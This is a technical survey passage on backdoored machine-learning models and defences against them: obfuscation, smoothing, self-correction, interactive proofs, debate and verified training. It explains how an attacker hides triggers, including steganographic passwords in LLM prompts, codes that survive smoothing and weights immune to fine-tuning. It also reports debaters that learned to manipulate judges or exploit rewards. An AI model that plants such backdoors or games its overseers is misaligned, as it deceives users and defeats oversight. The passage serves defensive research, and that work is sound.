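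Kalavasis and colleagues explain that hiding the backdoor behind a logical formula that is satisfiable only in the dishonest model would not work, because NP-hardness does not guarantee a way to generate hard instances.

The password would be the same in every trigger, so anyone who captured one trigger could make others. The signature prevents this because it covers the rest of the input. The random Fourier backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues was also white-box undetectable, but anyone with one trigger and its original input could copy the backdoor.

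The version for language models hides the password by steganography, which conceals one message inside another, because text has no least significant bits. A writer could encode a 0 by spelling a word correctly and a 1 by including a common typing error. A 128-bit password would need 128 suitable words. The circuit contains two complete language models, and the password switches it from the honest one to the malicious one. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that a suitable steganographic method exists. They do not claim that this version resists copying, because it has no signature.

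These backdoors are easier to deal with than the one in the proof for circuits when the defender has the suspect input. Adding a little noise to an image would destroy the password, and a second language model could correct the spelling in a prompt. Kalavasis and colleagues mention both defences but expect that modified attacks could get past them.

Bogdanov and colleagues object that the honest models in this theorem must also contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them contrived. An inspector can refuse every obfuscated model, just as they can refuse a classifier with unexplained noise in its last layers, and this would not burden honest developers unless obfuscation became customary. Even then, an honest developer could give an auditor the original circuit and the random numbers that the obfuscator used, and the auditor could repeat the obfuscation and compare the results. A backdoored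 model would fail this test if its developer presented a clean circuit as the original, because iO preserves behaviour exactly. The auditor would still have to check the original for backdoors, but the original would be an ordinary network.

### The cost of iO

Nobody can yet obfuscate a useful neural network in this way. In *Diamond iO* (2025, last revised June 2026), Suegami, Bottazzi and Park write that iO "remains far from practical". They replace a slow step of earlier constructions with matrix products. By their estimates, this makes the step at least 2^118 times faster, and it now takes up less than 10^−31 per cent of the time needed to run the obfuscated program. Even if the step took only a nanosecond, one run would last more than 10^24 seconds, over two million times the age of the universe.

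Programs with very short inputs are an exception, because a complete table of a program's outputs is already a perfect standard form. The table has about a million entries for 20-bit inputs, but more than 10^19 for 64-bit inputs. The *Machina iO* roadmap from PSE, a team at the Ethereum Foundation, set the third quarter of 2026 as the target for obfuscating programs with inputs of at least 64 bits. For comparison, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.2 million bits.

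Developers could use informal obfuscation instead, but its record is poor. Jain and colleagues report that attackers broke all 97 entries in a 2021 contest for such methods before it ended.

The slowness does not affect the theorems, which require only polynomial running time. They would lose their support if iO turned out not to exist. iO rests on the three established assumptions when the inspector has an ordinary computer, but on newer ones when the inspector has a quantum computer. Diamond iO, for example, relies on two recent variants of a standard lattice problem, and PSE still lists cryptanalysis of both as future work. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists several other candidates meant to resist quantum computers, including one from 2025 that uses a newly defined lattice problem. These newer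 assumptions deserve less confidence, given how many proposals failed after 2013.

Other researchers are reducing the assumptions needed. Montgomery and Patranabis (2025), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Ring Key-Homomorphic Weak PRFs*, build iO from pseudorandom functions whose outputs under different keys can be added and multiplied. Some applications need iO that resists attackers with subexponential running time. Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO*, removed this requirement for one way of obfuscating programs with inputs of any length. The proof for circuits never had this requirement because it uses iO only once.

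### From learnable to obfuscatable

Classes of functions differ in how much they help the attacker in the game. Any class with an efficient learner can be defended, and so can some classes without one. A class that can express obfuscated programs has no efficient defence.

| Class of functions | Efficiently learnable? | Efficiently defendable? |
|---|---|---|
| Any efficiently PAC learnable class | Yes | Yes, by relearning and voting |
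| Polynomial-size decision trees, uniform inputs | Unknown from random examples | Yes, by checking the depth of the leaf |
| Random-oracle functions with one listed exception | No | Yes, by reading the exception |
| Polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth | No, if discrete cube roots are hard | Unknown |
| All polynomial-size circuits | No, if one-way functions exist | No, if one-way functions and iO exist |

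Enlarging a class of functions never makes it easier to defend, since the attacker can still choose any function from the original class. Neural networks can simulate circuits gate by gate, so the class of all polynomial-size networks is undefendable under the same assumptions as the class of all polynomial-size circuits.

That class includes networks whose number of layers grows with the size of the input. If the number of layers is fixed, a circuit of logarithmic depth can do the same computation, because each layer mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and such a circuit can add a long list of numbers. A single pass through a network with a fixed number of layers therefore falls in the row where nobody knows whether defence is possible. A language model writing a long answer makes one pass per token and feeds each token back in, which can add up to a much deeper computation.

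## Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Mitigation means getting correct behaviour from a model that may have a backdoor, without determining whether it has one. This may be possible even when the user has no way to detect a backdoor. In Or Zamir's comparison, it is like washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. A bank could apply mitigation to every classifier it buys.

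### Overwriting and smoothing

Vaikuntanathan and colleagues suggest defending against a signature backdoor by replacing the part of each input that could hold a signature with zeros or random bits before it reaches the model. This destroys any signature, so the classifier gives the same output as it would without the backdoor. In a photograph, randomising the lowest bit of every colour value changes each value by at most one level in 256, which should not affect a good classifier's output.

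To remove the backdoor by overwriting part of the input, the bank has to know where the signature could be. If Snoogle expects the bank to randomise the lowest bits, it can hide the signature in the second-lowest bits instead, though this makes the triggers slightly more visible. The overwritten part must also contain nothing the classifier needs, so the bank can't overwrite the free text of a loan application.

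Randomised smoothing requires a limit on the trigger's size instead of its location. The user makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, and takes the model's most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in every entry and the most common answer has probability p. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed model then gives the same answer to every input within a distance

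R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. As Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, point out, R must exceed the size of the trigger for smoothing to remove the backdoor.

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and noise with a standard deviation of 10 levels, if 99 per cent of the noisy copies get the same label, the smoothed answer cannot change within a distance R of about 23. A 512-bit signature in the lowest bits moves the image by at most √512, or about 22.6, so it cannot change the smoothed answer. The noise scrambles the signature in practically every copy.

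This stability holds for any model, even one from a malicious developer, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that smoothing reduces accuracy only slightly if the correct answers and the distribution of inputs vary smoothly. A user can also measure the drop in accuracy on test data. Adding more noise protects against larger triggers but makes the answers worse.

An attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that survives it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using error-correcting codes. In a crude version, Snoogle divides the image's 150,000 colour values into 512 groups of about 290 and stores one bit in each group's total. The check divides the number line into intervals 1,500 wide, labelled alternately 0 and 1. To store a bit, Snoogle moves the total to the middle of the nearest interval with the right label, which changes each colour value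 by at most about five levels. The noise typically changes a total by only about 170, so all 512 bits survive in more than 99 per cent of the copies, and the majority vote returns Snoogle's answer.

The 512 bits must contain both a short message and its signature, because noise alters the rest of the image and would invalidate any signature on it. Anyone who captures a trigger could therefore hide the same bits in another image. In this version, Snoogle gives up non-replicability but defeats the smoothing.

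Smoothing also fails if the attacker targets a particular input. Snoogle could build a classifier that approves every form within a certain distance of one favoured applicant's form. All the noisy copies of that form would fall inside the corrupted region, so the smoothed classifier would be stable but wrong. Almost no other genuine application would be that close, so the bank's accuracy tests would not reveal the problem.

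### Further training

The bank might instead train the delivered model a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor, which would take much less work than training a new model. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how much slightly changing that weight alone would affect the loss, a measure of the model's error. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a developer can rewrite any network, adding one layer and increasing its size by a constant factor, so that it computes the same function as before and still does if any single weight changes. The gradient is therefore zero, so gradient descent leaves the network unchanged, for any number of steps and any loss function.

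Most natural versions of the signature backdoor already persist in this way. A network that never changed during training would look suspicious, but Snoogle could protect only the signature check and leave the rest trainable. The theorem does not cover every kind of further training. Weight decay, for example, shrinks all the weights slightly at each step regardless of the model's outputs, so it would alter the check and might break it.

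### Self-correction

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense that queries the model far from the suspect input, which avoids the weakness of smoothing. It adapts an idea that computer scientists developed in the 1980s for programs that are usually right. Suppose a calculator gives wrong answers on a randomly scattered 15 per cent of its inputs. To add x and y, a user can pick a random number u, compute x + u and y − u on the calculator, and then add the two results on it. The chance that any of the three calculations goes wrong is at most 45 per cent, so the final answer is right more often than not, and the most common answer over many repetitions is almost certainly right.

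The same approach works against a backdoor if the correct answers follow a linear rule. Let each input x be a list of numbers modulo a prime, and let the correct answer be f(x) = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ for coefficients the bank does not know. Linearity means that

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for every r. Snoogle supplies a model M that agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of inputs, which Snoogle can choose as it likes. To find f(x), the bank picks r at random and computes M(x + r) − M(r).

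For instance, let f(x) = 7x modulo 101, and suppose Snoogle has set M(20) to 0 when the correct answer is 39. If the bank draws r = 55, it asks for M(75), which is 20, and M(55), which is 82. The difference is −62, which equals 39 modulo 101. Only two of the 101 possible values of r, 0 and 20, give a wrong answer.

In general, r and x + r are each uniformly random, although they depend on each other. Each is a corrupted input with probability ε, so the result is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε. If ε is 0.1 per cent and the bank takes the majority answer from 11 attempts, the probability of a wrong answer is less than one in ten trillion. This holds for every input x, including one that Snoogle has chosen or signed, because the bank practically never runs the model on x itself. Smoothing offers no such guarantee, because its queries stay close to x.

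Polynomials need more queries. Alam and Saalmann describe a standard method for a polynomial of degree d, again with numbers modulo a prime. The defender draws a random line through x, queries the model at d + 1 other points on it, and works out the value at x from those. For degree 3, the formula is

f(x) = 4f(x + b) − 6f(x + 2b) + 4f(x + 3b) − f(x + 4b),

where b is the random direction. If the model is wrong on at most 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs, about 8 per cent here, all the queries return correct values at least two thirds of the time. A cubic polynomial in 1,000 variables has about 168 million coefficients to learn, but correcting one answer takes only four queries per attempt.

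### What the guarantee promises

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues distinguish local from global mitigation. A local mitigator receives one input and returns a corrected answer, as in these examples. A global mitigator produces an entire clean model. Either must use considerably fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the user could just train one.

Their definition of security compares the mitigator's output with an ideal model, or a distribution of ideal models, that depends only on the data and not on what the developer supplied. The output must be essentially the same as this ideal for every sufficiently accurate model the developer might deliver. The developer's choice among those models, including whether to deliver one with a backdoor, then has almost no effect on the output.

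The user can check on a fairly small random sample that the supplied model is accurate enough, but has to trust that the correct answers have the right structure, such as being close to linear. The attacker controls the model but not the world it describes. This reverses the roles in Christiano and colleagues' game, because here nature chooses the distribution and the attacker may choose the input.

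### From modular arithmetic to real numbers

The random shift fails for ordinary real-valued data. If incomes on a form range from 0 to £200,000, adding a random amount to a high income often gives a number outside that range, and a model that is accurate on genuine forms may be wrong there. Even inside the range, the distribution of x + r depends on x, so an attacker could corrupt the model's outputs in the region where the shifted inputs tend to fall.

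Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead draw two points on a line through x so that each point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the permitted region. They assume that this region is bounded and convex, and that genuine inputs are uniformly distributed over it. Choosing points uniformly along the line would not work. In a 100-dimensional ball, the inner ball of half the radius holds only 2^−100 of the volume. If x is at the centre, points chosen uniformly along the line would land in the inner ball half the time, and an attacker could corrupt all of it without any measurable loss of accuracy.

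With the correct distribution, both points usually lie near the edge of the ball and close to each other. Extending a line from them back to x magnifies small errors by a factor of about n, the number of entries in the input. The theorem therefore guarantees an answer within δ of the ideal one only if the model is within δ/(20n) on nearly all inputs. If a bank's form has 100 entries and it wants credit limits accurate to within £1,000, the supplied model must be accurate to within 50 pence on nearly all inputs. But the bank needs no new labelled examples, and the number of queries does not depend on n.

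The attacker can still choose where within the £1,000 margin the answer falls. A second method removes any systematic bias and reduces the growth in errors to about n^0.9, but it needs labelled examples and assumes the noise in the true labels is not malicious. For polynomials of degree d over the real numbers, errors can grow by a factor of order (nd²)^d. With 100 entries and degree 3, that is roughly 700 million, ignoring constants.

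### Extracting a clean model

The global mitigator works on lists of n bits, again uniformly distributed. Every function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities. A parity records whether the number of 1s in some set of the bits is even or odd. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues require the correct function to be close to one whose non-zero weights are all at least τ in size. An accurate model must have nearly the same weights, so it contains the important parities whatever backdoor the developer has added. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds them by querying the model. The defender then discards the model and estimates the weights from trusted examples.

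Suppose the correct answer depends on only 10 of n = 1,000 bits. There are about 10^23 ways to choose 10 bits, and if the number of relevant bits grows like log n, no known method finds them efficiently from random examples as n grows. The defender can, in effect, learn which bits matter from the untrusted model. But the model's error rate must be of order τ² or less. Here τ is about 0.002, so the model can be wrong on only a few inputs in a million.

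### When mitigation is easier than detection

A corrected answer can also be used to check the model's answer. If the bank knows that f(x) is 39 and the model answers 0, the model is wrong on this input. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, ask whether detection and mitigation are always equivalent. In their setting, an honest trainer publishes a model, an attacker who has studied it sends an input, and the defender responds. A defence by detection must flag the input if the model's answer is wrong. A defence by mitigation may compute a new answer, and must either get it right or flag the input. Neither defence may flag many ordinary inputs.

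For classification, detection and mitigation are equivalent, up to constant factors in the error rates. A detector becomes a mitigator by passing on the model's answer together with the flag. Conversely, a defender with a mitigator can flag any input where its answer differs from the model's. Each input has only one correct label, so if the mitigator is right, the model is wrong wherever they disagree.

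That argument fails for generative tasks, where two different essays can both be good answers to the same prompt. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not. Its inputs have levels of difficulty, and a valid answer to an input of level k is itself an input of level at least k + √k. Reaching a higher level requires more training samples. An attacker can repeatedly feed the model its own answers until it produces an input that the model cannot handle, and then encrypt that input so that nobody can see its level.

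A model trained on a million samples would fail after roughly 2,000 such steps. With on the order of a thousand new samples, the defender can answer the hard input, because the attacker can get only slightly beyond the model's level. But no efficient detector can tell the encrypted hard input from an ordinary encrypted one, even with far more samples. The task is artificial, and the proof assumes strong cryptographic tools, including encryption that lets people compute on data they cannot read.

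Gluch and Goldwasser do not cover backdoors, and say it is unclear whether their equivalence for classification holds if the trainer is dishonest. But if a mitigator reliably recovers the correct label, comparing its answer with the model's still detects the trigger, even when the trainer is dishonest. Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defender can recognise the trigger of certain obfuscated circuits, so no efficient mitigator can recover the correct answers on those triggers either.

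Under cryptographic assumptions, external filters much weaker than the model cannot catch every harmful exchange if the model's developer is malicious, according to a 2025 result by Ball and co-authors. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) describe this result in *Alignment*.

### The distance to modern networks

Self-correction can be applied to a network of any architecture, but it requires a task in which the correct answer to one question follows from the answers to random other questions. Multiplication modulo a prime has this structure, so even a network with a trillion parameters would be easy to correct on that task. Most tasks that people give to large networks have no known structure of this kind. For example, the label of a photograph cannot be worked out from the labels of two random photographs, and adding two photographs together gives an image unlike those on which anyone has measured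 the model's accuracy.

The assumptions about data are just as restrictive, since real loan applications and images are far from uniformly distributed. If a bank's credit limits followed a linear rule in 100 variables, the bank could learn the rule from a few hundred examples and would have little need for Snoogle. The advantage over learning from scratch is larger for polynomials and for rules that depend on a few unknown bits, but in those cases the supplied model must be extremely accurate. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually work on real models.

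Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible "in any meaningful way". Paraphrasing a language model's prompt and taking the most common answer looks similar to self-correction but is closer to smoothing, because every paraphrase is about the same thing. If a developer had trained the model to give false answers about one company, it would give false answers to all the paraphrases. Self-correction would require a way to work out the truth about that company from the model's answers to random questions on other subjects.

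## Interactive proofs about a model and its answers

Self-correction requires nothing from the developer except the model. The bank could ask for more, and make Snoogle prove that the model or one of its answers is sound. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced a framework for this in the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing time questions a prover that may have unlimited time and may lie. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, state the two requirements for claims of the form "y is the correct output for x":

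- Completeness: some honest prover can convince the verifier of every true claim.
- Soundness: no prover, however powerful, can convince the verifier of a false claim with probability above a small number s, the soundness error.

The remaining uncertainty comes from the verifier's random choice of questions, so the guarantee holds for every input and every prover. A written proof is the special case in which the prover sends one message. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares this case to reading a proof in a book, where the reader cannot ask questions.

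### Catching a false claim

The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised around 1990, proves claims about the sum of a polynomial's values over all combinations of 0s and 1s. Suppose the bank has a rule that its classifier must never break, and a logical formula that is true on exactly the inputs where the classifier breaks that rule. Replacing "a and b" with ab, and "not a" with 1 − a, turns the formula into a polynomial g. On bit strings, g equals 1 where the classifier breaks the rule and 0 elsewhere, so its values sum to the number of violations, which Snoogle claims is zero.

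Take a classifier with two input bits that breaks the rule only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Then g(x₁, x₂) = x₁(1 − x₂), and the true sum is 1. All arithmetic is modulo 101.

1. The bank asks for the polynomial g(X, 0) + g(X, 1), which leaves the first variable open. The correct answer is X. But the bank checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total of 0, and for X they add up to 1. Snoogle therefore sends 1 − 2X, whose values, 1 and −1, pass the check.
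2. The bank draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and substitutes it for X. Snoogle's polynomial gives −9, so Snoogle must now defend the claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = −9. The true sum is 5.
3. The bank asks for the polynomial g(5, X). The correct answer is 5 − 5X, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. Snoogle sends −9X, whose values add up to −9.
4. The bank draws a second random number, say 8. Snoogle's polynomial gives −72, which equals 29 modulo 101. The bank computes g(5, 8) = 5 × (1 − 8) = −35 for itself, which equals 66. The numbers differ, so the bank rejects the claim.

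Each of Snoogle's polynomials is a straight line that meets the correct line at only one of the 101 points. Snoogle would have passed the check if the bank had drawn 34 in step 2 or 24 in step 4, and the probability of this was about 2 per cent. In general, with n variables, degree at most D in each, and a prime modulus p, a false claim passes with probability at most nD/p. For 1,000 variables, degree 10 and a modulus near 2^61, this is less than one in 10^14.

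The bank must draw each number after Snoogle has sent its polynomial. If Snoogle knew that the first number would be 5, it could send 78 + 46X. This passes the first check and has the correct value at 5, so Snoogle could answer honestly from then on. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) formalises the protocol in the proof assistant Isabelle.

### From searching to checking

A bank that searches for a faulty n-bit input by itself may have to try all 2^n possible inputs. With a prover's help, it checks n short polynomials and evaluates g at one point. Interactive proofs also exist for problems far beyond counting. *State of the Art Report* (2023) recounts Shamir's 1992 proof that every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, has one. PSPACE includes the question of whether any permitted input leads a network to a forbidden output,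 and Wurm's harder problem about patches that force a classification. White-box undetectability does not rule out such proofs, because it concerns efficient inspectors who work without a prover.

Finding a prover is difficult. Someone with the backdoor key can easily prove that a backdoor exists by showing a trigger, but has no reason to. An honest developer wants to prove that no trigger exists, and the general method is to add up all 2^n values of g. For 64-bit inputs, at a billion values a second, computing the first message alone would take almost 600 years. Most developers of clean models therefore could not supply the proof, so the bank could not treat a missing proof as a sign of a backdoor. Much of the research on interactive proofs for machine learning instead concerns narrower claims, for which an honest prover can also be efficient.

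### Certifying average accuracy

One such claim is that a model is about as accurate as possible. Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, describes a seller who asks $1,000,000 for a model with 80 per cent accuracy. The buyer can confirm the 80 per cent on a modest number of examples, but cannot tell from them whether a different model of the same kind would reach 95 per cent.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, define what the buyer needs. Let L(h) be the probability that a model h mislabels an example, and L(H) the lowest error that any model in a class H can achieve. With high probability, the verifier must either reject or end up with a model that satisfies

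L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε.

This must hold for every distribution of examples and every prover. The verifier can estimate L(h) by testing, and the prover must show that L(H) is not much lower.

For simple classes, a short certificate is enough. Let H contain the rules that predict repayment for everyone above some income threshold and default for everyone else. Suppose 10 per cent of applicants earn less than £20,000 and repay, while another 10 per cent earn more than £50,000 and default. A rule that is right about anyone in the low-income group has a threshold below £20,000, so it is wrong about the entire high-income group. Every rule in H is therefore wrong about at least 10 per cent of applicants. The seller names the two groups, and the bank checks their sizes on a small sample. If the seller's rule has an error of 12 per cent, the bank knows the rule is within two percentage points of the best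 in H.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues extend this to rules with many thresholds. Learning a class of VC dimension d takes on the order of d examples, but for these rules the verifier needs only about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε. For other classes, they prove that verification takes almost as many examples as learning. Shafer also presents a lower bound of order √d/ε² for every class, from work with Saachi Mutreja.

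A prover can also supply data that is hard for the verifier to get. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds the important parities in a function, needs the function's values at inputs it chooses. In the interactive version, the prover supplies these values, and the verifier includes some inputs whose values it already knows from random examples, so that it can catch a lying prover. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) improves this protocol so that the number of random examples the verifier needs does not depend on input length.

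None of this protects against a backdoor with rare triggers. Suppose an honest model h is within ε/2 of the best possible error, and Snoogle delivers a model h̃ that differs from h on a fraction η of inputs. Then

L(h̃) ≤ L(h) + η ≤ L(H) + ε/2 + η.

If η is at most ε/2, the backdoored model meets the definition, and the verifier can accept it without violating soundness. With ε at 1 per cent and one trigger in 10^18 inputs, the backdoor accounts for almost none of the allowed error. Lowering ε to 10^−18 would take on the order of 10^36 examples or more, by the lower bound Shafer presents. The bank could insist on a very simple class of model, such as an income threshold, which cannot contain a signature check, but a large neural network easily can.

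### Proving each answer

Amit and colleagues ask for a proof of every answer instead. In their scheme, a model gives an answer and then tries to prove it to a verifier, a fixed program that people have written and analysed. The verifier's soundness holds for all inputs and all provers, including a model from a malicious developer. The model's success is measured only on average over inputs. It is β-self-proving if, on inputs drawn from a given distribution, it convinces the verifier of its answer with probability at least β.

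If Snoogle plants a backdoor in such a model, a trigger can make it give a wrong answer, but the verifier will reject that answer except with probability s. The worst Snoogle can normally do is make the model fail to prove anything. This guarantee holds however well Snoogle has hidden the backdoor, because the verifier never inspects the model, but the verifier must come from someone other than Snoogle. If a question has several correct answers, Snoogle can still influence which one the model gives.

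Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 105 is 21, the model supplies the numbers −2 and 5, because

−2 × 252 + 5 × 105 = 21.

The verifier checks this equation and that 21 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 252 and 105 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 21 and cannot be larger. A model that claimed 7 would fail, because every integer combination of 252 and 105 is a multiple of 21. No false claim can pass both checks, so the soundness error is zero.

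They trained small transformers with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000:

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards when the verifier accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

To get the guarantee, users must set aside correct answers that lack proofs. These make up almost two fifths of all answers in the second row, but fewer than 3 per cent when the training data includes intermediate steps.

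The method requires a precise definition of a correct answer and an efficient way to check it. Mathematics often has both. If a model writes a proof in Lean, a formal language, Lean can check every step, so nobody has to trust the model. The bank has no such definition, since no program can determine today whether an applicant will repay a loan. A proof that the classifier output "approve" would not help either, because a backdoored classifier really does output it. Each task also needs its own verifier, and Amit and colleagues trained a separate model for the task they studied.

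### Debate and obfuscated arguments

For many questions, human judgement is the only available standard. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory models the verifier as an algorithm that executes every check exactly, whereas human reviewers make mistakes. People also cannot read a very long argument. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 to reduce the human's work. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a person or a weaker model judges the debate.

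*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a debate about a large change to a program. One debater wrote the code, and the other says that a particular function returns the wrong value. They argue about ever smaller steps until they disagree only about which version of a library the program uses, which the judge can look up. Irving and co-authors proved that such debates let a limited judge settle problems far harder than the judge could solve alone, but their proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

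When debaters have limited abilities, a dishonest one can hide a flaw where neither side can find it. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had arisen in experiments with debates. For example, a debater might claim that a number is prime when it is the product of two very large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. The opponent can quickly establish that the number is not prime, using a standard test that does not reveal the factors. But to win the debate, the opponent has to say which range contains a factor, then which part of that range, and so on. This amounts to factoring the number, which is intractable. An opponent who picks one of ten parts at random in each of ten rounds has a one in ten billion chance of finding a single hidden flaw.

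### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a debate in which the opponent does not have to find the flaw. The prover divides a claim into subclaims, and its opponent, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. It gains if it is right about the direction and loses if it is wrong, in proportion to the size of the estimate's error. The debate continues on that subclaim, and a human judges the last round.

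Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of 90 per cent, while maintaining that the main claim is false. If the prover picks a subclaim and says that 90 per cent is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, which averages zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero, so the estimator avoids a loss on average by being honest about its uncertainty.

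The main theorem states that for every prover, some estimator can keep the prover's expected reward for false answers close to zero, using a limited number of calls to the prover's own strategy. It also states that an honest prover can secure a positive reward against any estimator if it can answer every subclaim in its argument correctly and the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

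If a conclusion requires ten steps that must all be right, ρ is 10, because ten separate 1 per cent risks can add up to 10 per cent. If two thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, and the claim is that most did, ρ is 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim. Stability therefore suits conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence better than it suits mathematical proofs. If the only arguments for a true claim are unstable, the protocol rejects them, but instability does not help a dishonest prover. The 2025 preprint's definition of stability made its main theorem incorrect. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

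Stability also determines how much training the method needs. With ten subclaims per round, ten rounds and ρ = 4, a useful training signal appears after about 4^10 (a million) debates instead of ten billion. However, the bound on the estimator's size is large. It contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is 10. It also grows with the square of 4^11, because the estimator's errors must be smaller than the honest prover's reward of about one in four million. The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists. Constructing it as the proof does requires the correct answers, so in practice training would have to find the estimator some other way.

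The guarantee is only an average, so it does not rule out backdoors. If training reaches the right equilibrium, the prover answers correctly on more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions from the training distribution. A prover that lies on one question in 10^18 loses almost no reward, so debate training has practically no effect on that behavior. Running a debate about one suspect answer doesn't solve this problem, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not prove that the judge can tell who is right on every question. The theorem also requires an estimator that tries to win. If Snoogle supplied both debaters, it could build the estimator to concede whenever the prover's trigger appeared.

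### What judges do in experiments

Debate helps human judges on average. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about ten little-known developments in science and technology. They led about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. Reading a debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single adviser argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is not a significant change. Combining several people's judgements by weighted voting after a debate raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

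Among AI judges without induced beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that was not statistically significant.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, may explain some of this variation. They had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems, with or without a critic. The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on three of five pairs of models, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, and made no difference on the other two. Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation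 as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs.

Debaters can also exploit a judge's predictable weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton and co-authors trained debaters on rewards from a weaker model with fixed weights. The debaters exploited flaws in the reward less than models did under ordinary training on AI feedback. But Carro and colleagues report that debate training in another 2026 experiment, by Wells and co-authors, improved accuracy on mathematical problems while also teaching the debaters to manipulate the judge.

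## Proving how a model was trained

Few honest developers could prove that their model has no trigger, because that claim covers every possible input. Proving how they trained the model is easier, because the proof only has to cover a computation they have already carried out. In verified training, a developer proves that a declared training procedure, run on declared data and randomness, produced the model.

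Such a proof can succeed where inspection fails because it uses evidence that the finished weights do not contain. For example, in the compressing-layer backdoor of Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, an inspector cannot reliably tell from the matrix whether the developer chose a secret vector first. Evidence that the matrix came from a fair draw would settle the question. Finding a colliding vector would then be as hard for Snoogle as for anyone else.

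### From the data to the deployed model

Suppose the bank and Snoogle have agreed on a training program. A verified run then has five steps.

1. Snoogle commits to the training data, the code and any weights it starts from. A commitment is a short fingerprint, such as a cryptographic hash, that Snoogle cannot later match to anything else.
2. The two parties fix the random numbers, usually as a short seed that a public generator expands.
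3. Snoogle trains the model and keeps the intermediate results that the proof will need.
4. Snoogle proves that each update follows from the previous one and that the last update gives the final weights, to which it also commits.
5. The bank checks that the model it uses is the one in the proof.

Snoogle has to commit to the data before it learns the random numbers. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes attacks by a trainer who knows the current weights. The trainer can make up examples or reorder existing ones to push the model towards weights prepared elsewhere, even though every update is genuine.

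The proof in step 4 can be zero-knowledge, which keeps the data and weights secret. *ZKBoost* (2026), a system for models built from decision trees, defines soundness to mean that anyone who produces a valid proof must "know" a dataset D and a model M such that M = Train(D). If training uses random numbers r, the equation becomes M = Train(D, r), and the proof must also establish something about r.

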